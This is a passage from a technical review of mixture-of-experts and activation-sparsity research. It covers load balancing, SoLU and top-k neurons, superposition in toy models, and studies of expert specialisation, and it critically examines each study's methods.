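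Qiu and colleagues, most of them on the Qwen team, had the chips share counts of the tokens each expert received. Tokens then had to be spread evenly among the experts only over the global batch, which contains hundreds of sequences on many subjects. When there were too few chips to process the global batch at once, they kept a running count over successive small batches. The table compares the two methods at three model sizes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

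| Total / active parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 / 2.5 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 / 6.6 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The experts also became more specialised with global balancing. With small-batch balancing, the router sent code, mathematics and English literature to much the same experts, and no expert received more than 15% of the tokens from any of these subjects. With global balancing, many experts received over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code.

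A global batch contains both more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues ran a control to separate the two effects. They computed the penalty on a sample as small as the original small batch but drawn at random from the whole global batch. In the smallest model, perplexity was 8.04, the same as with global balancing, compared with 8.17 for ordinary small batches. Variety therefore explains nearly all of the gain. This supports the argument by Lasy and colleagues about small batches. Wang and colleagues think their own result on balancing may explain this finding, because the router learns to ignore what the tokens in a small batch have in common, which is often their subject and changes from one batch to the next.

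Global balancing slowed the largest model's training by 5.8%, mostly because it left traffic uneven on individual chips. Adding back a very weak small-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But global balancing has to start early. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching to it after 10,000 steps gave less than 60% of the improvement in perplexity, probably because routing settles early in training.

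The change made the experts more distinct and the model more accurate, but slightly reduced speed. Qiu and colleagues measured specialisation only by how often the router chose each expert for each subject, and they say they did not validate it more rigorously. An expert that receives a fifth of all mathematics tokens may still do several unrelated things with them. The results also don't show that specialisation improved accuracy, since relaxing the constraint on the router could have increased both.

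*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, measures specialisation with a Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from the model and measures how far the experts divide those features among themselves. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as the models got better at predicting text. The paper suggests there may be a best level of specialisation, beyond which more would not help. The index may share the known faults of sparse autoencoders, but if the finding holds, training only for the lowest loss will not automatically produce the most specialised experts.

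## Whether single neurons are easier to read when fewer are active

A single neuron is the smallest part of a network that a person might try to interpret, and sparsity might make neurons easier to read. If most neurons in a layer have to output zero, a feature spread thinly over many of them gets lost, so training should tend to give each feature its own neuron. Researchers have tested this in ordinary layers, where they can control how many neurons are active, and in mixtures of experts, where a router selects which neurons run.

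### ReLU and top-k activations

With ReLU, the number of active neurons varies with the input. A top-k activation fixes the number by keeping the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. If four neurons have input sums of −1.2, 0.4, 3.1 and 0.9, ReLU outputs 0, 0.4, 3.1 and 0.9, while top-2 outputs 0, 0, 3.1 and 0.9.

Networks with ReLU often become sparse without being trained to. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that on average 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses squared ReLU. Smoother functions such as SiLU rarely output exactly zero. For models that use them, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines "critical sparsity" as the largest share of activations that can be set to zero without losing more than 1% of performance.

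### Anthropic's SoLU experiment

An early attempt to make neurons readable by design changed little more than the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, multiplied each neuron's value by its share of a softmax taken over the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

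"Softmax Linear Units" compares standard models with versions using SoLU, an activation function meant to leave fewer neurons active at once. The pairs of models had 1 to 64 layers, and the largest had about 50 billion parameters. Evaluators looked at 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on the texts that activated each neuron most, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons passed in the standard version and about 60% in the SoLU version. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

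SoLU alone made the models perform about as badly as standard models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. The loss then matched that of a standard model between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

But LayerNorm also partly undoes what SoLU does. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it and LayerNorm enlarges it again, so it can still influence later layers. Researchers who look at the activations before LayerNorm see only small values and may ignore them. To look for such hidden features, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. The check was informal, not blind, and limited to one neuron, but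 it fits the idea that some features had moved into small activations instead of disappearing.

Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement. In a note added later, they became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several when weakly active. A model with LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models, so SoLU may not account for all of the gain.

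### Speed and accuracy of activation-sparse models

A top-k activation keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to exactly zero, so LayerNorm can't scale those back up. But the model then has to predict well with only a few active neurons per layer.

Recent results suggest that language models can work with very few active neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues used ReLU and added a penalty proportional to the average size of the activations. In a model with 2 billion parameters, an average of 24 neurons per layer were active for each token. Its mean accuracy on seven tasks was 48.8%, compared with 49.1% without the penalty. With custom software, it processed text 20.5% faster and used 17% less energy per token. The speedup is much smaller than the sparsity might suggest, partly because each layer still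 has to compute a gate value for every neuron to determine which are active.

The number of active neurons also varies widely around the average from token to token. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the most active token in a layer often activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. Fragments of web links activated few neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Someone tracing a prediction may therefore have to read the most neurons for the most informative words.

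You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, built top-k into a version of Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, so that about 1,106 of the 13,824 neurons in each layer were active. The layer uses less than half of the input's entries to score all the neurons, then finishes the computation only for those with the highest scores. Sorting the scores would be slow, so it estimates a cutoff from their mean and standard deviation:

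cutoff = mean + Q(1 − k/d) · standard deviation

Here d is the number of neurons, and Q gives the point on a bell curve below which a given share of values falls. Keeping 8% of the neurons puts the cutoff about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

The model performed about as well as Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks and used 2.5 times fewer FLOPs, partly because it also limited attention to 256 tokens. It generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a GPU. In shorter training runs, simply switching to ReLU or top-k gave a clearly higher loss. Speed also depends on the selection method. In a test in *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025), a feed-forward block took 33 milliseconds when dense, 89 with an older top-k method and 38 with the new one.

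These experiments show that activation sparsity can save some computation with little loss of accuracy. Neither Cetin's team nor You's tested whether the active neurons are readable.

### Do top-k neurons have clearer meanings?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a much smaller scale. They trained five-layer models on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to guess whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. The neuron was active in half of them, so random guessing would score 0.5.

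| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The dense model of the same width scored only 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than from having more neurons. The neurons were sampled at random, so the score describes typical neurons rather than the best ones. The score is still weighted toward strong activations, because the active examples were sampled in proportion to their strength.

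The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. From 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. In very wide, very sparse layers, many neurons almost never fire (22.9% of them in a layer with 16,384 neurons and 8 active). *TopK Language Models* (2025) also reports that highly sparse models perform well with a moderate increase in size.

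Clearer neurons also made individual predictions easier to trace. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues could set all but 11 neurons to zero and keep 95% of this probability. Some of the 11 responded to particular words in the prompt, one to hunger, and later ones to verbs. Setting only those 11 to zero left 20% of the original probability, so other neurons could partly make up for their loss. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability. The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, which directly shows how compressing a layer can make its neurons polysemantic.

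Neurons in ordinary dense models may be more useful than is usually thought, which weakens the case for building sparse ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. The neurons were about as readable as the features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less readable over the full range. Elhage's team ran into the same problem with SoLU. It suggests that top-k helps partly by removing the weak activations that are hardest to interpret.

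### Experts as small as one neuron

An expert can itself be a single neuron, in which case expert sparsity and activation sparsity are nearly the same thing. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each feed-forward layer with a large pool of such experts. A router selects a few, and the layer's output is

output = Σ gᵢ (aᵢ · x) bᵢ

where gᵢ is the gate weight, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the neuron's input and output weights. The neurons have no activation function, so once the router has chosen, the layer applies a simple linear formula. In the largest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters were active for each token. These models predicted text better than dense models trained with the same amount of compute, and adding ReLU to the neurons made them worse.

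Schug then trained a four-layer version on TinyStories and compared the combinations of neurons that the router chose for different tokens. Names had similar combinations, and the closest matches for "dog" included other animals. The closest matches for "wore" had no clear connection. Because these comparisons are between whole combinations of neurons, they don't show whether each neuron has a meaning of its own.

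### Superposition in toy mixtures of experts

Standard experts have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and researchers hope they need less superposition because the router sends each expert only some of the tokens. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using small networks adapted from *Toy Models of Superposition*.

In the main experiment, each input x is a list of 100 features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The dense network compresses the list into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

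h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The mixtures divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and run 1, 2 or 5 of them on each input. Each selected expert produces its own x′, and the mixture takes their sum, weighted by the gate.

Each feature has one column in W, which gives its direction. The squared length of that column is about 1 if the network stores the feature fully and 0 if it ignores it. Adding up the squared lengths and dividing by the number of dimensions, m, gives the number of features per dimension. Three features stored in two dimensions would give 1.5, and anything above 1 means superposition. For a mixture with experts e, the measure is

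features per dimension = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

where k is the number of experts that run, m is now the number of dimensions in one expert, and pₑ measures how much the mixture uses expert e.

The dense network had the most features per dimension. The ratio fell as the number of experts rose, and it stayed close to 1 in the mixture-of-experts networks. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs more accurately than every mixture, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Superposition helped the dense network store more information, so in this experiment the mixtures' cleaner representations came with less accurate reconstruction.

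The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the difference between the dense network and the four-expert mixture. Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average gate weight, which are the same only when one expert runs at a time. If they used gate weights, dividing by k, the number of experts that run at a time, would cut the result to a half for the 10-expert mixture and a fifth for the 20-expert mixture. The result would then fall even if superposition stayed the same. The share of experts that ran was also nearly constant across the three mixtures, between 20% and 25%, so this experiment doesn't test whether sparser routing reduces superposition.

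Another set of experiments did vary that share, using two or three features and one active expert. In a dense toy network, a small change in how rare or important a feature is can cause an abrupt switch, for example from ignoring the feature to storing it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues found these abrupt switches in their dense networks, but the changes became mostly gradual with more experts. Experts that behaved differently from the dense network also had less superposition. The researchers conclude that it's misleading to think of a mixture as a collection of separate dense networks, because the router changes what each expert learns.

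Less superposition doesn't necessarily make neurons readable. Chaudhari and colleagues call a representation "more monosemantic" when its features interfere less, whether or not each feature has its own neuron. In a layer of two neurons, features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both features.

### Probing neurons in real mixtures

To find out whether the same holds for full-sized language models, Herbst and colleagues compared six mixtures with six dense models. They used 58 concepts that are easy to identify automatically, including parts of speech, LaTeX fractions, Python-style loops and words in capitals. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well k neurons can detect a concept. For each concept it works as follows:

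1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. Pick an expert, or a feed-forward layer in a dense model. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
3. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activation on examples of the concept and on the other tokens.
4. Select the k neurons with the largest differences, and train a simple classifier on them with 75% of the tokens.
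5. Test the classifier on the remaining 25%. The score, F1, combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of real examples that it finds. A perfect score is 1.
6. Repeat for every expert or layer, and report the best result.

If a single neuron identifies a concept nearly as well as 64 do, the concept seems to have a neuron of its own. One neuron often scored close to the best possible result in the mixtures but did much worse in the dense models, where adding more neurons closed part of the gap. The mixtures did better in all four categories of concepts.

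Herbst and colleagues argue that total size doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which also has 7 billion parameters. They also found that scores tended to rise as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than sparser mixtures such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic.

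### How much of the gap comes from the method

Reporting the best expert favours models with many experts, because the method has more candidates to choose from. The table gives the number of candidates, calculated from the layer and expert sizes that Herbst and colleagues list.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 0.35 |
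| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 768 | 2.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1.0 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,848 | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 3,055 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 4.7 |

OLMoE has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, so it has more chances of containing one that matches a given concept. The sparser mixtures also have more experts, so having more candidates could explain part of the trend with routing sparsity. Six mixtures that differ in many other ways are too few to separate the effect of sparsity from that of the number of candidates.

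Luck also raises the best score more when there are many candidates and few test tokens for each. In an invented example, every probe has a true accuracy of 80%, errors are independent, and the router spreads tokens evenly. Each OLMoE expert would then have about 156 test tokens, and the best of 1,024 experts would score about 90%. Each Qwen3 expert would have about 78, and the best of 6,144 would score about 95%. Each OLMo-7B layer would have 1,250, and the best of 32 would score only about 82%. This matches the reported ranking even though all the probes are equally good. Luck has this effect only if the paper used the same test tokens to choose the best expert and to report its score, as its description suggests. Choosing on separate tokens would remove the effect, but not the advantage of having more neurons.

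The routing filter can raise the scores too. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before applying it, but the router may send an expert mostly examples of one concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Unless they rebalanced the tokens after filtering, some near-perfect scores may reflect how the router sorts tokens more than how any neuron responds to the concept.

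Even on balanced data, the router's filtering makes the task easier. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX brackets and French verbs would be polysemantic in a dense model, but in an expert that never receives French, it would appear to detect only brackets. This helps someone tracing that expert, because the neuron only runs on the tokens the expert receives. But some of the neuron's apparent selectivity comes from the router, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a coarse filter. The neuron may also detect only a fraction of the brackets in a text, since other experts handle the rest.

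A high probing score doesn't prove that a neuron represents a concept, because the neuron may respond mainly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed single neurons for how well they told each of 1,500 two-word phrases apart from other text, and got an average AUC of 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But the text that activated each chosen neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

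The same check gives some independent support for mixtures of experts. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1% of cases, which Shabalin and Piotrowski consider far beyond what a dense model could reach. They attribute the high match rate to the mixture's much larger number of neurons, so it doesn't show that routing makes each neuron easier to read. The reason may not matter to someone who only needs to find a neuron for a given concept.

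A fairer comparison would sort the tokens with OLMoE's router, probe OLMo-7B's neurons on the same groups of tokens, and select from the same number of neurons in each model. If OLMo-7B then matched OLMoE, the router's sorting and OLMoE's larger pool of neurons would explain the original gap. In that case the expert, with its restricted set of tokens, might be a better unit to interpret than the neuron. Herbst and colleagues went on to label hundreds of whole experts automatically.

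## What individual experts specialise in

If every expert had one speciality that a person could describe, a routing log would list the specialities used, and someone tracing a prediction through Qwen3-30B-A3B could check eight descriptions per layer instead of thousands of neurons. Researchers have looked for such specialities in many models, with conflicting results. Some found experts that specialise in subjects such as law or programming. Others found experts that handle particular tokens, narrow tasks or bundles of unrelated themes, and some found little that a person would recognise.

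### Subjects or tokens

The simplest way to see what an expert specialises in is to count how often the router selects it on texts from different sources. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, defines an expert's specialisation in a domain as the share of that domain's tokens that the router sends to that expert. The model runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an expert with no preference would receive 12.5% of the tokens from every domain. OLMoE's experts clearly departed from that rate, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a similar finding by the developers of DeepSeek-V3.

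The experts in Mixtral-8x7B showed almost no specialisation by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that the router used them in nearly the same proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and that only a mathematics dataset differed slightly. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that experts in another model had little preference for subjects or programming languages but a very strong preference for particular tokens, which went to the same few experts whatever the context. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) found experts in six models that favoured certain parts of speech.

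Some of these differences probably come from training. *OLMoE* suggests that Mixtral's experts are alike because its developers built them from an existing dense model, Mistral. The routing rule can also matter. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer. With ordinary top-k routing, most experts received every kind of text at about the same rate. With a router based on ReLU, a single expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), each task went mainly to its own expert only when the training objective rewarded this directly, and adding that reward left accuracy about the same.

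Counting can't easily separate a token from its meaning, because the two usually go together. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, separated them with two tests on six models. In one, they compared pairs of sentences containing the same word, used either in the same sense or in different senses, as in carrying camping gear and sound that carries over water. In the other, they kept the sentence and replaced one word with another of similar or different meaning. They scored the overlap between the two sets of experts as

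score = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of selected experts that match and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In every model, overlap was higher when the meaning was the same, and the effect was generally strongest in the middle layers. But it amounted to only a few hundredths on this scale, so meaning influences routing without accounting for most of it.

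Expert selection depends more on token identity in early layers than in later ones. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would select from the current token alone, and their F1 score fell from 0.47 in layer 4 to 0.30 in layer 12. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the same model the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's token specialists resulted from too little training.

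### One narrow task per expert

Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specialising in a subject or detecting particular tokens. To label an expert, they gave a language model the 20 texts on which the expert's weighted output was largest, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most strongly at those points. The language model then wrote a one-sentence description.

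They then tested each label by giving a language model ten new texts on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts in the layer were active, and asking it which texts fitted the label. They tested every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names from endings such as "-amine". Another promotes the vocabulary of patents and legal documents, and a Qwen3 expert specialises in the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

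The labels also let them predict an expert's behaviour on new prompts. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they had a language model write 20 prompts based only on the expert's label. Each prompt had a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In a sentence about the elephant in the room, for example, the trigger was "the" and the target was "room". The expert was usually either the largest direct contributor in its layer to the target word's score or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time.

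These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer. Any expert that runs and raises the target's score is automatically among the top eight, and a router that used all experts equally would leave out a randomly chosen one 87.5% of the time. The test supports the claim that a label partly predicts when an expert runs. It can't show how much of the expert's activity the label covers, because every prompt was based on the label.

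To measure how narrow the experts are, Herbst and colleagues divided OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. They compared the mix of clusters that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more when the clusters were fine than when they were broad. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, since splitting a cluster into smaller ones can raise the difference but never lower it. An expert that promoted several small, unrelated groups of tokens would also produce a large gap, so the result doesn't establish that each expert has a single task.

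### Bundles of unrelated themes

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about what an expert specialises in. Under domain specialisation, everything it handles belongs together, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do. Under superposed specialisation, which they think is the normal case, it handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated themes. An expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, for instance, responds to words for bruises and other injuries, code and formal notation, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components.

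They argue that each expert has to take several narrow themes because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. It may be better for those themes to be unrelated. A token about diodes is unlikely to involve bruises too, so one expert can handle both with little interference, much as rare features can share neurons. The scattering caused by small-batch balancing would also tend to give each expert unrelated themes.

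To test the two hypotheses, they used SAE features as stand-ins for narrow themes:

1. For each expert, estimate how much every SAE feature helps it pass the cutoff for selection, and keep the 20 features that best distinguish tokens on which it runs.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
3. Group the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.
4. Count how many clusters the expert's 20 features fall into.

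A perfect domain specialist would have all 20 in one cluster. If the features fell into 50 equal clusters at random, the expected number of clusters would be

50 · (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6

The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

This is good evidence against experts that specialise in a single narrow theme, but weaker evidence against experts that specialise in a broad domain. Fifty clusters divide the features fairly finely, so a programming expert's features could easily fall into separate clusters for syntax, error messages and web pages. The averages are also about a third below the random figure, so an expert's features have something in common. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so two similar experts can't share features, which may make each look more mixed than it is.

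Other results support this. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b with an F1 score of 0.73 when they used all the SAE features active on a token, but only 0.19 when they used one feature per token. They also repeated Mixtral's subject test on 10 million tokens from 16 sources. Most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total, though a few received far more from GitHub or arXiv.

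### Why the labels score so differently

Lasy and colleagues turned their approach into a labelling method called RouterInterp. For each expert, a language model reads examples for 45 features. All the examples for a feature activate it, but only some go to the expert, and the language model describes what separates those from the rest. A second language model uses the description to decide whether the expert was active in new texts. Lasy and colleagues tested a version of Herbst and colleagues' method in the same way, along with a list of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert.

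| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of 100 tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels from the largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In a later test on one of the same models, labels of the kind that mostly scored above 0.8 in the original paper averaged only 0.31. Much of the drop comes from the mix of examples. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. In the later test, only 15 of every 100 texts were active, close to how often an expert really runs, so the same strategy would score 0.26. The later test also required a closer match between the text and the label.

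An expert's label also depends on which active texts are used to write it. Herbst and colleagues used the texts on which the expert's output was largest, while Lasy and colleagues used any text containing a token sent to the expert. A label can describe an expert well when its output is large but miss most of the cases in which it runs. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the labels based on large outputs were so narrow that they scored zero. Labels for single neurons have the same problem.

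RouterInterp's descriptions are better but far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, their precision was 0.47, so more than half of the texts they marked as active were not. Covering 45 features instead of 25 made the average description about 90 tokens longer but raised the score by only about 0.03. Human judges agreed with the language model's decisions about as often as they agreed with each other, although this check covered only 150 examples.

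### A core of generalists

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) challenge specialisation in a different way in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that a small group of experts in each layer, which they call a standing committee, receives much of the gate weight whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and calculated each expert's average gate weight in each domain. Candidates for the committee were experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, where k is the number of experts the model runs. From these, they kept those with the best combinations of high and stable rank.

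The committees that Wang, Xu and colleagues highlight had two to five members. In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the total weight. The committees received between 51% and 67% in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between 30% and 44% in three layers of OLMoE. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" often went to committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. The researchers conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar and that other experts supply specialised knowledge.

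However, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the gate weights only at the last token of each sample, unless they state otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way whatever the subject, so the committee may consist of the experts that handle this ending. Load balancing is another reason for doubt, because if 4 of 64 experts took 70% of the weight on ordinary text, the balancing penalty should have corrected this during training. The researchers also analysed general web text, but their main figures come from MMLU.

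They also tested whether the committees matter by suppressing them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to 0.12 when the layer was shallow, 0.09 when it was in the middle and 0.03 when it was deep, and in more than a third of cases the model gave no answer. This shows that the model needs these experts, but not what it needs them for. Removing whichever experts carry most of the weight is likely to do damage, whatever their role. As they acknowledge, they did not suppress other experts for comparison.

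### Specialisation as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick look for the cause of specialisation in the vectors that reach the router. Their Proposition 1 limits how much the router's scores for two tokens can differ. Apart from a small remainder, the limit is the distance between the tokens' vectors, counting only the directions in which tokens vary most, multiplied by how strongly the router responds to those directions. Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, while the scores of other tokens can differ more.

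If this is right, experts specialise because the earlier layers place similar tokens close together. A standing committee could also arise this way, from information that most tokens share, such as common syntax. An expert's role would then be hard to interpret when the tokens the model represents as similar don't seem similar to a person, which may happen.

To see whether it does, they took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two solutions as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different writers overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same writer. Two solutions to the same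 problem by the same writer overlapped much more.

The writer seems to affect expert use about as much as the problem does, which is not what one would expect if experts followed content. But all the texts were mathematics, so we can't learn much from the test about broader subjects. In a separate comparison, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that web text and mathematics tended to produce different vectors and therefore to use different experts. In the mathematics test, they did not compare different writers on different problems, so we can't tell how much of the 60% comes from a shared problem or a shared writer and how much any two solutions would have in common.

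Lower-ranked experts are especially hard to explain with a broad description. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 most important of the 2,048 directions in the vectors, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40% of tokens. Which expert ranks sixth often depends on small details of the vector that a short label is unlikely to capture.

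Expert use can also change when a model moves from processing a prompt to generating an answer. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but expert use diverged as the model generated its answer to the question. Deleting 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts but much more on answers. An instruction-tuned version of ERNIE-4.5 did not show a comparable effect. In models that do show it, labels based only on input text may miss part of what an expert does.

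### Subfields within broad domains

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured what each expert adds to a layer's output. They trained an SAE with about a million features on the combined output of the experts in layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum, so the activation of any active feature splits exactly into one term per expert:

activation = Σ gᵢ (w · Eᵢ(x)) + b

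Here w holds the feature's input weights and b is a constant. An expert with a gate weight of 0.1 whose output matches w strongly, say w · Eᵢ(x) = 20, adds 2.0 to the feature. An expert with a gate weight of 0.3 but w · Eᵢ(x) = 1 adds only 0.3. Zhuo and colleagues discarded negative terms and calculated each expert's share of the positive total.

These shares were much more uneven than the gate weights. The table shows averages for layer 30. For each token, the experts were ranked separately in each column.

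| Rank | Gate weight | Share of a feature's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 51% |
| 2 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.5% |

The 51% is an average over whichever expert contributed most at each token, so it doesn't show whether the same expert always leads on a given feature. To test for consistency, Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of each feature over 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominant if its average share was at least 20%. Between 85% and 93% of features, depending on the layer, had one or two dominant experts. Different experts also dominated largely separate sets of features. About 40% of all pairs of experts had no dominated features in common, and on average about half of the features an expert dominated had no other dominant expert.

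They point out that 20% is far above the 0.8% each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally. For a narrow feature, though, 0.8% is too low a baseline. The tokens that activate the feature resemble one another, so the router tends to send them to the same eight experts, each of which would have 12.5% if they contributed equally. If one of those experts always had the highest gate weight, that weight alone could take it past 20%. Some of the dominance may therefore reflect consistent routing more than differences in what the experts compute.

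For layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues had a language model describe up to 2,000 features per expert, summarise the most frequent words in a short label for each expert, and sort the 128 labels into groups, which gave eleven domains. Computing had 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and page layout) had 21, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Experts within a domain covered different subfields. For an expert on Java, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for a random sample from the other experts. For a geometry expert, the figures were 78.1% and 2.0%.

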